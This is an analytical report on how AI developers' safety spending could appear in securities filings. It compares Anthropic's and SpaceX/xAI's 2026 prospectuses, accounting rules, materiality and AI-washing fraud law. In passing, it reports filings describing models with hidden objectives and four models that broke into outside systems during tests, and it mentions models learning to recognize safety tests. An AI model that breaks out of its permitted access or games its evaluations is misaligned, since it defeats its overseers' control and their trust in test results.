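Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely. He reads the terms as letting them overrule the trust if the employees vote with them, and thinks the trust will take charge only after enough founders have left. He also considers the trust a body for good corporate governance more than for AI safety. Anthropic's description partly fits that view, because it lists AI safety as one of four kinds of expertise for trustees, alongside national security, public policy and social enterprise.

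Under this arrangement, public shareholders could not outvote Anthropic's founders, whether they wanted the company to cut safety research to raise profits or to publish a safety budget.

### Anthropic's figures

The listing quickly settled questions about Anthropic's finances that outsiders had been trying to answer from leaks. The leaked revenue figure for the first quarter of 2026 was $4.8 billion, close to the $4.7 billion found by subtracting second-quarter revenue from the published half-year total. Second-quarter revenue was $11.6 billion, compared with a leaked projection of $10.9 billion, and operating profit was $974 million, compared with a leaked projection of $559 million.

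Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, but Rijo notes that $72.4 billion of it was non-cash changes in fair value. According to Mowshowitz, the loss arose because the rising value of Anthropic's stock forced the company to revalue notes it had issued to investors. The operating loss for the same six months was $693 million. The net loss therefore does not show how much Anthropic spent on safety or on anything else.

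Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter on revenue of $17.0 billion. According to Rijo, the company attributed the loss primarily to $5.0 billion of computing hired on short-term contracts and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches donations. It singled out these two costs because they explained why a profit had turned into a loss. The company could disclose safety research spending in the same way if it ever had a similar effect on a quarter's result, but a steady budget would not need an explanation.

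Mills mentions Anthropic's computing commitments, minimum payments and possible defaults, but no amount for safety. Anthropic had already published one figure elsewhere. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that in a September 17 analysis, Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its AI research and development computing between July 13 and 20, and that AI-driven research and development used about 12 percent. The two categories could overlap because Anthropic's models do some of its safety research.

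The 6 percent is a share of research computing, not of staff or total spending, and it excludes the chips used to serve customers. It covers only eight days, so a single large training run or safety experiment in that period would have shifted the percentage without any change in policy.

Anthropic's safety spending in dollars can only be estimated roughly. The leaked ratio of computing costs to revenue implied a computing bill of about $6.1 billion for the second quarter. If research and development took between a quarter and three quarters of that, and safety took 6 percent of the research share, then safety computing cost between about $90 million and $275 million for the quarter, or 0.8 to 2.4 percent of revenue. Salaries would add to that, and the total also depends on what Anthropic counts as safety work. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests, for example, makes it both safer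 and easier to sell.

Anthropic says it published the figure to help the public follow the pace of AI development. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organizations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. The evaluators would verify the company's safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures like these.

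If Anthropic carries out this plan, the evaluators could reveal more about its safety effort than its SEC reports do. But the SEC's forms do not require the plan, and Anthropic could stop publishing the numbers without breaking any reporting rule. A private developer could publish similar numbers just as easily, so this figure is not evidence that listing leads companies to disclose safety spending.

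### Candid or restrained?

Commentators disagree about how honest the prospectus is. Mills calls it an "unusually candid warning" about building a business on a technology that may become harder to control, and says that no company in modern history has gone so far in listing its risks. None of the four large technology companies described anything like models corrupting their developer's safety research, which supports her view.

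Mowshowitz reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He thinks Anthropic plays down the danger considerably, as well as its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. In his reading, the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and mostly treats alignment as an ordinary engineering problem. He believes it wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business.

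Mills judges the filing against other companies' prospectuses, while Mowshowitz judges it against what Anthropic and its leaders say elsewhere. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. A statement that AI "could pose" such a risk is mild next to that estimate. But Amodei was talking about AI in general, not Anthropic's models alone, and a company that put a probability in its prospectus would have to defend the number in court.

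The quoted passages partly support Mowshowitz's claim. Anthropic refers to "our models" when it describes bad code, hidden objectives and loss of control. But when it discusses the end of humanity, it refers to AI in general and presents the danger partly as a concern that people hold, leaving readers to connect that danger to Anthropic's own models.

His claim about costs is harder to assess. On the cover of its prospectus, Anthropic tells investors that profit is only one of the interests its directors must balance, and it says it accepted a serious commercial loss in its dispute with the Pentagon. But Mowshowitz also finds that Anthropic will not slow the development of frontier models on its own. It is willing to admit outside evaluators, but wants the rest of its plan for pacing AI development to apply across the industry. An investor could reasonably conclude that safety will not cost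 the company much as long as its rivals also refuse to slow down. Critics who think Anthropic has weakened earlier commitments would probably agree.

A company selling shares has a motive to give that impression, since buyers pay less for a business that expects to sacrifice profits. The warnings do not seem to have deterred buyers. Financer reports that Anthropic announced a price range of $70 to $78 on November 10 and sold the shares for $83 eight days later. Investors may have dismissed the catastrophic warnings as exaggerated, or they may have taken them seriously and bought anyway, because avoiding the stock would not protect them from a disaster that kills everyone. Securities law works through investors' decisions, so it can do little about a danger that investors cannot avoid by selling.

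### xAI inside SpaceX

SpaceX's prospectus reveals less about its AI developer partly because of how the company is organized. SpaceX's amended Form S-1 (2026) explains that xAI acquired the social network X in March 2025, before SpaceX bought xAI. Because the companies were already under common control, SpaceX restated its accounts as if they had all belonged to the group throughout the periods shown. The financial history investors received for the AI business therefore also includes the social network.

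SpaceX reports its results in three segments: rockets, the Starlink satellite internet service, and AI. According to Tunguz, an investor who analyzed the filing, the AI segment consists of advertising on X, subscriptions and xAI's computing infrastructure, and brings in 17 percent of revenue. It lost $6.4 billion in 2025, more than the $4.4 billion that Starlink earned. Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing* reports that the segment lost another $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026. AI accounted for $7.72 billion, or about 76 percent, of the group's $10.1 billion in capital spending that quarter.

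The earlier leak about xAI put its 2025 cash burn at about $1 billion a month, while the AI segment's loss works out to about $530 million a month. Both figures can be right, because a company pays for a data center while building it but spreads the cost over several years in its reported results. The segment also includes X's income and expenses.

The $1.25 billion a month that Anthropic pays for the Colossus 1 data center will presumably appear in the same segment. That is $3.75 billion a quarter, more than the segment's loss for the first quarter of 2026. The segment could therefore become profitable largely because a competitor rents xAI's chips, even if Grok, xAI's chatbot, still loses money. An outsider trying to work out xAI's safety spending would first have to separate model development from advertising and this rental business. This would be harder still if spending on X's content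 moderators and xAI's safety researchers came under one heading.

Journalists who covered the filing mostly wrote about harm that Grok had allegedly already done. Satter, Wang and Dastin reviewed a draft for Reuters before SpaceX published it. In the draft, SpaceX warned that agencies around the world were "actively investigating and making inquiries" about social media and the use of AI, including the spread of harmful content. According to the story as carried by The Jerusalem Post, SpaceX cited allegations that people had used its AI products to create explicit images without consent and sexualized content representing children. SpaceX added that it could lose access to some markets, "which has occurred in the past."

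In the public version of its prospectus, SpaceX told investors that Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes, which produce raunchy images or voice responses with fewer safety filters, could bring regulatory scrutiny and damage its reputation, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. This risk factor is unusual because SpaceX could remove most of the risk by withdrawing the two modes. The disclosure shows that the company knows about the danger and has decided that the features are worth it.

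MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026) reports that SpaceX also named three laws as particular risks for xAI: the EU's AI Act and state laws on frontier AI in California and New York. All three impose safety duties on developers of the most capable models. Risk factors are meant to warn investors, so SpaceX presented these safety rules as a threat to the business that could bring costs and liability.

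SpaceX did publish one amount connected with unsafe AI, the $530 million it had set aside as of December 2025 for possible losses in litigation, partly because of complaints that Grok had created sexualized images. Accounting rules require a company to record such a provision once a loss is probable and it can estimate the amount, but no equivalent rule requires it to report what it spent to prevent the damage. A developer that invested heavily in filters and avoided the lawsuits might therefore have no comparable figure to report.

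### The two filings compared

| | Anthropic | SpaceX (owner of xAI) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the accounts cover | One AI developer | A rocket, satellite and AI group; xAI shares a segment with the social network X |
| Latest AI results in the accounts | Operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion, July to September 2026 | Segment loss of $2.5 billion, January to March 2026 |
| Prominent AI warnings | Misaligned models, declining ability to measure alignment, cyberattacks, catastrophe beyond what insurers can cover | Sexualized images, modes with fewer filters, investigations, new AI laws |
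| Harm or enforcement already disclosed | Four models broke into outside systems during tests | Loss of access to some markets; complaints about Grok's images |
| Control | The trust elects most directors; the founders have 50.1 percent of general votes | Elon Musk, through shares with ten votes each |
| Nearest figure to safety spending | About 6 percent of research computing over eight days, published on Anthropic's website | $530 million set aside for litigation, only partly about AI |

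The two companies followed the same rules on risk factors. Their warnings differ partly because Grok's image generator had already caused a public scandal, while Anthropic sells mainly to businesses. The difference probably also reflects habit, since Anthropic has discussed catastrophic risk in public for years. Omitting the subject from its prospectus would have invited the charge that it was telling investors one thing and everyone else another. A developer that says little about such dangers in public is under less pressure to include them.

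Musk's Class B shares let him elect a majority of SpaceX's directors for as long as he holds most of that class, so SpaceX is also a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules. Outside shareholders who wanted SpaceX to do more safety research, or to publish what it spends on that research, would have to persuade him. Anthropic's trust could in principle appoint directors who insist on either.

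## Where safety spending would appear in a company's accounts

US accounting rules provide no line for safety spending, so directors who wanted to publish a developer's figure would first have to find the money in several lines that also hold much larger sums. Four disclosure rules could in principle lead to disclosure of the amount. The most promising covers the costs that a company's top executive regularly sees.

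### Following the money

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private body whose standards the SEC recognizes, writes the accounting rules for US companies. Most technology companies sort their costs by function, such as research, sales or administration.

Suppose a developer employs a researcher to study whether models hide their objectives. Her salary normally counts as a research and development expense, because FASB defines research as a search for new knowledge that may lead to a new or better product. The cost of renting computing power for her experiments does too. If the company buys the chips instead, it records them as an asset and spreads their cost over several years, and the share of that cost attributable to her experiments still counts as research and development.

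FASB does not count routine quality control of a commercial product as research, so once a model is on sale, the cost of monitoring it for misuse may fall under cost of revenue, which is the cost of delivering the product to customers. The pay of staff who write policy papers or deal with regulators usually belongs in general and administrative expenses.

| Safety work | Usual place in the accounts | Larger costs in the same place |
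| --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment research, both pay and computing | Research and development | Training new models |
| Tests for dangerous abilities before release | Research and development | Training and ordinary product testing |
| Screening customers' requests for misuse | Cost of revenue | Computing that answers those requests |
| Policy work and legal compliance | General and administrative | Executives, lawyers, offices |
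| Protecting model weights from theft | Divided among several lines | Ordinary information technology |
| Grants to outside safety researchers | General and administrative, or donations | Other gifts |

Even a full breakdown by function would therefore leave safety spending scattered, and some developers sort their costs by type of expense instead. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) lists $8.95 billion for computing and infrastructure, $3.15 billion for personnel and $3.17 billion for sales, marketing and partnerships in the first half of 2026, out of about $17 billion in operating expenses. This grouping counts the researcher's salary with other staff pay, and her experiments with the computing that serves customers. FASB requires companies to disclose their total research and development expense somewhere in the accounts, but that total doesn't show safety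 spending separately.

OpenAI's accounts for 2025 use a different layout. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, describes a leaked copy of the audited statement, which the writer Ed Zitron obtained and the *Financial Times* verified. The statement shows revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, with a separate line for cost of revenue. Microsoft received about 81 percent of the cost of revenue and close to half of the total costs. Readers can identify Microsoft as OpenAI's biggest supplier, but they cannot tell how much of what it supplied went to safety research.

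Outside analysts can combine sources to estimate how a developer divides its spending. Epoch AI, a research group, split the spending of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (Zhipu), into research computing, computing for customers, staff and other costs. It puts Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion for research computing, $2.7 billion for serving customers and $2.9 billion for staff. Safety is not one of the categories, even though the two Chinese companies published detailed financial documents for their listings.

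### Management's discussion of results

Item 303 of Regulation S-K sets the content of management's discussion and analysis. When a line in the accounts changes materially from one period to the next, the company must explain the reasons in both numbers and words. The rule also covers material changes within a line that offset each other. A developer that moved $2 billion from safety research to training new models would report the same research total, but it would have to explain the shift if the amounts were material.

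Few safety budgets are likely to be large enough for that. A developer could double a modest safety budget and still truthfully attribute the growth in its research costs to new models, which would account for most of it. But companies sometimes quantify fairly small effects. The research firm Sacra reports Anthropic's estimate that price cuts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. That was under 4 percent of third-quarter revenue.

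Item 303 also requires a company to discuss known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on its results. This requirement could matter more for safety than the rule on past changes. Anthropic has told investors that it may imminently reach a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which would trigger extra safety rules. If its managers expected those rules to delay a major model or use much of its computing power, they would probably have to discuss the consequences for revenue and costs. But they could describe a delay without giving any figure for the safety work that caused it.

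Item 303 also requires a company to describe its material cash requirements, and this disclosure is more likely to cover costs the company has already agreed to pay. Rijo notes that the commitment to Google's cloud in Anthropic's prospectus rose from $114.5 billion to about $121.3 billion in the week between the first filing and the amendment. According to Sacra, $69.8 billion of Anthropic's total commitments fall due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026. Some of the computing power Anthropic is buying will go to safety research, but the contracts are for capacity, and Anthropic can decide later how to use it.

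A company may also publish adjusted measures of profit next to the official ones, provided it shows how it calculated the adjustment. Franzen reports that Anthropic turned a first-half operating loss of $693 million into an adjusted profit of $1.62 billion by leaving out stock-based pay and noncash donations. A developer that published its "profit before safety research" would have to reveal the amount it had left out. But it probably couldn't publish that measure, because the SEC's staff considers that excluding normal, recurring cash expenses can be misleading.

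### Staff numbers and the cost of regulation

Item 101 of Regulation S-K covers the description of the business. Since 2020 it has required companies to describe their "human capital resources", including the number of people they employ and any measures or objectives they focus on in managing the business. Companies have to disclose this information only if it is material to an understanding of the business as a whole.

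The SEC deliberately left the choice of measures to each company. If a developer's executives set a target for the number of safety researchers and used it to manage the company, the developer might have to disclose the target. A developer that employs safety researchers without managing to such a target can report its total staff and describe its recruitment and retention. A witness in court gave the count of about 200 people working on safety at OpenAI, and Item 101 would not clearly have required OpenAI to publish that count even if the company had been listed. A staff count would also leave out safety research done by AI models.

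Another paragraph of Item 101 requires a company to describe the material effects of complying with government regulations on its capital spending, earnings and competitive position. For environmental rules, this includes an estimate of material capital spending on pollution control facilities, so the SEC has long asked for a dollar figure on one kind of harm prevention. The paragraph's general wording covers AI laws, so a developer would have to describe the cost of complying with them if it were material. The paragraph doesn't cover safety work that no law requires, which includes much of the research on keeping future models under control.

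### The costs that the chief executive sees

Large companies divide their results into segments based on how their managers view the business. FASB's rules refer to a "chief operating decision maker", the person or group that allocates resources and assesses performance, usually the chief executive. According to Deloitte's *5.11 Segments*, an operating segment is a part of the company that can earn revenue and incur expenses, has separate financial information, and has results that this decision maker regularly reviews. One way to identify segments is to look at the reports the decision maker periodically receives.

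Until recently, a company could report a segment's revenue and profit and reveal little about the costs in between. FASB (2023) changed this in Accounting Standards Update (ASU) 2023-07, after investors asked for more detail. According to PwC's summary, a company must now disclose an expense category if it is significant to the segment, is included in the segment's reported profit or loss, and is either regularly provided to the decision maker or easy to compute from information that is.

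The update was already in force when SpaceX and Anthropic listed. According to BDO's *Segment Reporting Under ASC 280*, it applies to fiscal years beginning after December 15, 2023, and to interim periods in fiscal years beginning after December 15, 2024. It also covers companies with only one reportable segment, according to Grant Thornton's *FASB expands segment disclosure requirements*, which could include a developer that sells little besides AI.

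Segment reporting is the most promising route for safety spending because its expense categories come from the company's own management reports. If the chief executive receives a monthly table with a row for safety, that row can become a disclosure. RSM's *FASB issues final standard on segment reporting disclosures* states that the expenses can be direct, shared or allocated. BDO's *FASB Updates Segment Reporting Disclosures* adds that companies do not have to reconcile them to the expense lines in the main accounts. A single figure could therefore combine researchers' pay, the computing power they use, the monitoring of deployed models and policy work, which the main accounts keep apart.

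Safety spending would appear as a separate segment expense only if the developer added up its safety costs as a category, using its own definition, and regularly sent the total to the decision maker. A one-off study would not be enough. The costs would also have to be included in calculating the segment's profit, and the company would have to consider the amount significant. FASB has set no percentage threshold for significance, and RSM writes that management decides.

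Anthropic may be close to meeting some of these conditions. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company tracks its revenue divided by its computing costs, a ratio it calls "compute efficiency". The ratio was 2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, when Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on computing. Anthropic has also shown that it can measure the share of its research computing that goes to safety, since it published an estimate of 6 percent covering eight days in July.

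According to Epoch AI's numbers, research took about 60 percent of Anthropic's computing costs in 2025. If it took the same share of the $5.6 billion, research computing cost about $3.4 billion in the second quarter, and 6 percent of that is about $200 million. This rough estimate is near the middle of the range that the leaked figures implied, though the 60 percent comes from the previous year. Anthropic's managers have the real inputs. If they gave the chief executive the safety percentage and the total cost of research computing every month, the dollar amount would be easy to compute. That amount would then meet the condition about what the decision maker receives, even if nobody at the company had ever written it down.

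Whether $200 million is significant would be harder to settle. It is about 2 percent of the quarter's operating costs. A finance department could reasonably call that too small, and a director who had approved the company's statements about catastrophic risk could reasonably disagree.

The same test gives different results at larger companies. SpaceX would have to compare xAI's safety costs with its AI segment instead of the whole group, so a smaller amount could be significant. Alphabet has reported some of the cost of developing its general AI models under "Alphabet-level activities", outside its segments, and the segment rule does not require the same breakdown of costs there.

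The rule also gives executives a reason not to request regular reports on safety spending. A chief executive who wants to keep the safety budget private could ask for staff numbers and test results instead of costs, or ask about the budget only when a decision is due. *FASB Approves New Requirements for Disclosure of Big Expenses by Segment* reports that companies whose senior executives do not receive a breakdown of expenses need not disclose one, but must state that the executives don't receive it. That would be an awkward admission for a developer that advertises its commitment to safety. However, a company that discloses other significant expenses, such as computing and pay, does not have to explain why safety isn't among them, so readers of its accounts could not tell whether the chief executive never sees a safety figure or sees one every month and considers it insignificant.

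The SEC's staff can find this out by asking for the decision maker's reporting package, as it sometimes does when it reviews segment reporting. EY (2024) reports that the staff made segment reporting, including the new expense disclosures, a particular focus of its reviews in 2024. If the staff asked Anthropic about this, the exchange should appear in the letters that the SEC can release from mid-December 2026.

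### The breakdown by kind of expense

FASB issued a second update, ASU 2024-03, in November 2024. Listed companies must apply it in annual reports for fiscal years beginning after December 15, 2026, and in quarterly reports for fiscal years beginning after December 15, 2027. A company that uses the calendar year will first apply it in its 10-K for 2027, which will come out in early 2028, and in its 10-Q for the first quarter of 2028. Newly listed companies that qualify as "emerging growth companies" can put off new accounting rules, but Anthropic did not claim that status on the cover of its S-1.

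Under this update, a company must show in a note how much of each relevant expense line in its income statement consists of certain kinds of cost. The main ones are inventory purchases, employee pay, depreciation and the amortization of intangible assets. The company must also describe in words what makes up the rest of each line.

For a developer that reports expenses by function, the note will show how much of its research expense is pay and how much is depreciation on its own chips. Analysts will be able to see whether research is becoming less dependent on people. But the note will divide costs by what the company bought, not by their purpose, so pay for safety work will be in the same figure as pay for work that makes models more capable.

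Rented computing power, probably the largest research cost at several developers, isn't one of the listed kinds of expense, so it will often end up in the remainder. Companies that already report personnel as a separate line have even less to add, because a line that contains only one kind of expense needs no further breakdown.

### A worked example and the 5 percent rule of thumb

A hypothetical listed developer has revenue of $40 billion and a pre-tax profit of $3 billion. It spends $20 billion on research and development, including $400 million on safety. The safety spending is 1 percent of revenue, 2 percent of research and development spending, and about 13 percent of pre-tax profit.

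Accountants often use a rule of thumb that an error smaller than 5 percent of profit is probably immaterial. For this developer, 5 percent of profit is $150 million. The safety budget is more than twice that, but this alone doesn't mean the developer must disclose it.

SEC Staff Accounting Bulletin 99 (1999) discusses the 5 percent figure as a way to start assessing misstatements, meaning wrong amounts, wrong classifications and omissions of information that accounting rules require. The test compares what a company reported with what it should have reported. It doesn't require a company to divide a correct total into smaller parts.

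| What the developer does | Reported research expense | Reported pre-tax profit | Size of the error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Records the $400 million in research, correctly | $20.0 billion | $3.0 billion | None |
| Wrongly treats the $400 million as an asset | $19.6 billion | $3.4 billion | Profit 13 percent too high |
| Wrongly puts the $400 million in cost of revenue | $19.6 billion | $3.0 billion | Research 2 percent too low, profit correct |
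| Moves $200 million from safety to training new models | $20.0 billion | $3.0 billion | None |

Only the second row, which leaves out any depreciation on the supposed asset, clearly fails the 5 percent test. In the last row the company has halved its safety budget, and its accounts are as accurate as before. If it had cut the $200 million without spending it elsewhere, profit would have risen by nearly 7 percent, and Item 303 might have required it to mention the cut as a reason for the improvement. Reinvesting the money in more capable models makes the cut much easier to miss.

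The bulletin's main purpose was to stop companies from relying on the rule of thumb alone. The staff wrote that small errors can be material, for example when they hide a failure to meet analysts' forecasts or turn a loss into a profit. Suppose analysts expected the developer to make $3.05 billion, and it made $3.0 billion but reported $3.1 billion because it wrongly left $100 million of safety costs out of its expenses. The error is only 3.3 percent of profit, but it hides the developer's failure to meet the forecast.

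A developer cannot prove that its safety spending is immaterial by showing that it is 1 percent of revenue. The threshold of 5 percent of profit also rises and falls with profit, for reasons unrelated to safety. If profit fell to $100 million the next year, the threshold would drop to $5 million. Auditors often switch to another base, such as revenue, when a company is close to breaking even.

### Is safety spending material to investors?

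Items 303 and 101 both depend on materiality, as do fraud claims, so it matters whether a reasonable investor would consider the amount a company spends on safety important. The argument that they would has five premises.

1. A serious incident could cost a developer's shareholders a great deal.
2. Regulators could fine or restrict a developer with weak safeguards.
3. Customers buy from a developer partly because they trust its models.
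4. Developers present their safety work to investors as a strength.
5. The amount a developer spends on safety helps investors judge how exposed it is to these risks and how far to believe its claims.

Anthropic's own warnings, including the one about an incident too large for the insurance industry to cover, give the first premise good support. Franzen adds that some of Anthropic's agreements with outside evaluators of its models expose it to uncapped liability for certain third-party claims. Investors might have used more information about the risk even though such warnings did not deter them from buying Anthropic's shares, since the price shows only that they found the risk acceptable.

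The regulatory threat is now real. Franzen reports that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, sent Anthropic an investigative demand in October 2026 about subjects that included product safety and security. The demand does not establish that Anthropic did anything wrong. Skeptics can argue that a company can tell investors about an investigation directly, which may be more useful to them than a budget. An agency will mostly want to know what a product did and what the company promised, so a large budget would be a weak defense if a model had harmed people. The second premise supports disclosure only if low spending warns of trouble earlier than the investigation does, which is plausible but unproven.

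Customers' trust matters a great deal to a company whose customers can leave quickly. Usage-based sales brought in 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and its five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months, according to Sacra. Yet some customers would prefer fewer safeguards. Sacra also reports Anthropic's estimate that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms contributed 5 to 7 percent of revenue in those nine months. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of the $33.2 billion total. Not all of those violations were dangerous, since the estimate includes breaches of commercial terms, but strict enforcement could cost Anthropic more than its safety research does.

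This objection weakens the claim that safety attracts customers, but has less effect on the claim that safety is material to investors. An investor who thinks safeguards drive customers away has as much reason to want the figures as one who thinks they attract customers.

As for the fourth premise, Anthropic told investors on the cover of its prospectus that its corporate structure is "consistent with our commitment" to AI safety and responsibility. A company would be unlikely to put this on the cover if it thought no investor cared. But the cover does not mention an amount, and investors could care about a company's reputation for safety without caring about its safety budget. The premise is more persuasive against a developer that tells investors about the size or growth of its safety effort, since that developer has chosen spending as the measure.

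Most of the disagreement is about the fifth premise. Spending measures effort, and a developer could waste $400 million on tests that its models have learned to recognize while a rival achieves more with $100 million. A high figure could also mean that a company's models are unusually dangerous and need more work. Investors face the same problem with research and advertising budgets, but they still use those figures because they can compare them over time and ask about changes.

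The case for materiality is strongest when safety spending changes. If the hypothetical developer has spent around 2 percent of its research budget on safety for three years, investors learn little from the latest 2 percent figure. If it cut the figure to 0.5 percent shortly before releasing a much more capable model, many investors would want to know, especially if it had kept advertising its caution. Even then, materiality alone would not oblige the company to publish anything. As in *Macquarie*, a disclosure item would have to cover the cut, or the cut would have to make an earlier statement misleading.

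### Research that makes models both safer and better

Any figure for safety spending depends on how a company classifies work that serves both safety and commercial purposes. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it, owes much to researchers who wanted AI to follow human intentions. It also helped turn language models into products that people would pay for. A model that follows instructions reliably is safer in most settings and also sells better. Research into how a model works internally can expose hidden objectives and help engineers fix ordinary faults.

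Suppose the hypothetical developer spends $100 million on work with no purpose except safety, such as testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. It spends another $900 million on training methods and research that make its models both safer and more useful. Its accountants could defend at least three totals for safety spending: $100 million, the full $1 billion, or $100 million plus a share of the $900 million.

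| Method | Safety spending | Share of research spending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count only work that has no other purpose | $100 million | 0.5 percent |
| Add a third of the shared work | $400 million | 2 percent |
| Add all of the shared work | $1 billion | 5 percent |

The first method excludes some of the most valuable safety research because that research is also profitable. The last method counts work that the company would have done anyway to sell its product. The middle method is a compromise between the two, but its choice of one third is arbitrary.

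An economist might prefer to ask what the developer would have stopped doing if it had cared only about profit. This comes closest to measuring what safety costs the company, but nobody can observe what the company would have done in that case. Managers would have to estimate it, and auditors would have little evidence to check the estimate against.

The segment rule avoids this problem by accepting whatever categories the decision maker uses. This makes the rule workable but limits comparisons between companies, because two developers doing identical work could report $100 million and $1 billion. Comparisons over time would be more reliable only if each company kept its definition fixed and disclosed any change. Otherwise, the hypothetical developer could double its reported safety spending from $400 million to $800 million by relabeling more of the shared work as safety, without doing any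 additional work.

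## AI washing and what the SEC must prove

A developer that told investors it had doubled its safety effort when it had only relabeled other research could be liable for fraud, even if its accounts broke no rule. The closest cases so far concern AI washing, or misleading investors or customers about what a firm's AI does or how much the firm uses AI. *The First Real Test*, a survey of the cases by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, traces the term to "greenwashing", which means exaggerating a product's environmental benefits.

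No securities statute mentions AI washing, so the SEC must prove the same kind of fraud as it would against anyone who sells shares by lying about a company's assets. When the victims are customers, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) usually takes the lead. Holland & Knight (2026) report that the FTC has also charged vendors that supplied deceptive marketing material for other companies to use.

### Four kinds of conduct under one name

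Some companies claim to use AI that does not exist. Delphia, an investment adviser, said its AI used clients' data to give them an investing advantage, but it had never built such a system.

Some firms have a working system but exaggerate what it does. Velikodny (2026), in *Regulating AI Deception in Financial Markets*, gives the example of a hedge fund that advertises an "AI-driven" strategy when its software follows simple fixed rules. These cases can be hard to prove because people disagree about what counts as AI. Numerical claims are easier to test. A frontier developer would be exaggerating in this way if it advertised a benchmark score without mentioning that it had trained the model on the answers.

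A company can also hide the people or the supplier behind a product. The customer may get what they paid for, but the investor has bought into a different business from the one the company described. If a person needs three minutes to place each order, a million orders take 50,000 hours of work, and the next million take another 50,000. Software could handle the second million at little extra cost. A hidden supplier also matters to investors because it can raise its price or sell the same technology to a competitor.

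Finally, some cases are ordinary investment scams that merely mention AI. Weil's *Recent SEC and DOJ Enforcement Actions and Charges* discusses the case against Ramil Palafox, the founder of PGI Global. In April 2025, the SEC accused him of running a cryptocurrency and foreign exchange fraud of about $198 million. He had advertised an AI-powered trading platform, but even without that claim, he would still have promised investors returns that his business could not pay.

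A rough test for AI-washing cases is therefore how much of the fraud would remain without the claims about AI. If nearly all of it would, the case shows little about how the law treats statements about AI. The same caution applies to two default judgments that the SEC won in 2026, which could easily be listed as AI cases because of the defendants' names. The SEC's *AI Investment Education Foundation Ltd* (2026) and *AI Financial Education Foundation Ltd* (2026) describe the judgments. The SEC accused both defendants, which were purported investment advisers, of making false or unsupported statements in a form they had filed with the agency.

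### The elements of fraud

The SEC relies mainly on Rule 10b-5 under the 1934 Act and Section 17(a) of the 1933 Act. In a typical case under Rule 10b-5, it must prove four things:

1. The defendant made an untrue statement or a misleading half-truth.
2. The fact in question was material.
3. The statement had a connection with the purchase or sale of a security.
4. The defendant acted with scienter, the legal term for an intent to deceive.

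Appeals courts also accept recklessness as scienter. Recklessness usually means that the danger of misleading people was so obvious that the defendant must have been aware of it. Another part of the rule covers deceptive schemes, such as a staged demonstration.

Section 17(a) applies to the offer or sale of securities and has three parts. In *Aaron v. SEC* (1980), the Supreme Court held that only the first requires scienter. The SEC can prove a violation of the other two by showing negligence, a failure to take reasonable care.

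| Provision | What it prohibits | State of mind the SEC must prove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule 10b-5 | False statements, half-truths and deceptive schemes connected with a purchase or sale | Intent or recklessness |
| Section 17(a)(1) | Schemes to defraud in an offer or sale | Intent or recklessness |
| Section 17(a)(2) | Obtaining money or property through a false statement or half-truth in an offer or sale | Negligence |
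| Section 17(a)(3) | Practices that operate as a fraud on the buyer | Negligence |

Suppose a chief executive tells investors that her company's model completes 90 percent of customers' tasks without human help, and the true figure is 60 percent. If she had read a report with the true figure, the SEC could use Rule 10b-5. If she took the 90 percent from a sales demonstration without asking how it was measured, she may only have been negligent, and the SEC would use Section 17(a)(2) instead. If her engineers tested carefully but gave her a wrong figure that she had no reason to doubt, she probably violated neither.

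The lower standard matters especially to private developers. Section 17(a)(2) applies only when someone obtains money or property through a false or misleading statement, and a developer that raises a new round every few months is nearly always asking investors for money. But most courts do not allow private investors to sue under Section 17(a), so these investors have to prove scienter under Rule 10b-5. They must also show that they relied on the false statement and that it caused their loss, while the SEC does not have to prove that anyone lost money.

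Section 17(a) and Rule 10b-5 also cover private companies that sell shares, even when the sale is exempt from registration. The blood-testing company Theranos was private when, according to the SEC, it raised more than $700 million by misrepresenting what its analyzer could do. In 2018 its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, agreed to pay a $500,000 penalty and to stay out of the management of public companies for ten years.

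Vague praise is usually not fraud. Courts call it puffery and assume that reasonable investors ignore it, so a company is fairly safe saying "our AI is revolutionary" but not "our AI completes 93 percent of orders." Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026) describes a recent ruling in which the chief judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery granted partial summary judgment in a fraud case about inflated AI claims. On this account, a company can be liable if it attracts investment by presenting its AI as a working product when it isn't. The ruling applied Delaware fraud law, not Rule 10b-5, but Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware companies.

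### Nate and Albert Saniger

The most important pending case concerns Nate, a private startup with a shopping app that was supposed to fill in the checkout page of any online store. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged its founder, Albert Saniger. According to the SEC's *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025), he raised over $42 million by telling investors that AI completed the purchases without human involvement. These claims are still allegations, but they show how the SEC would try to prove each element.

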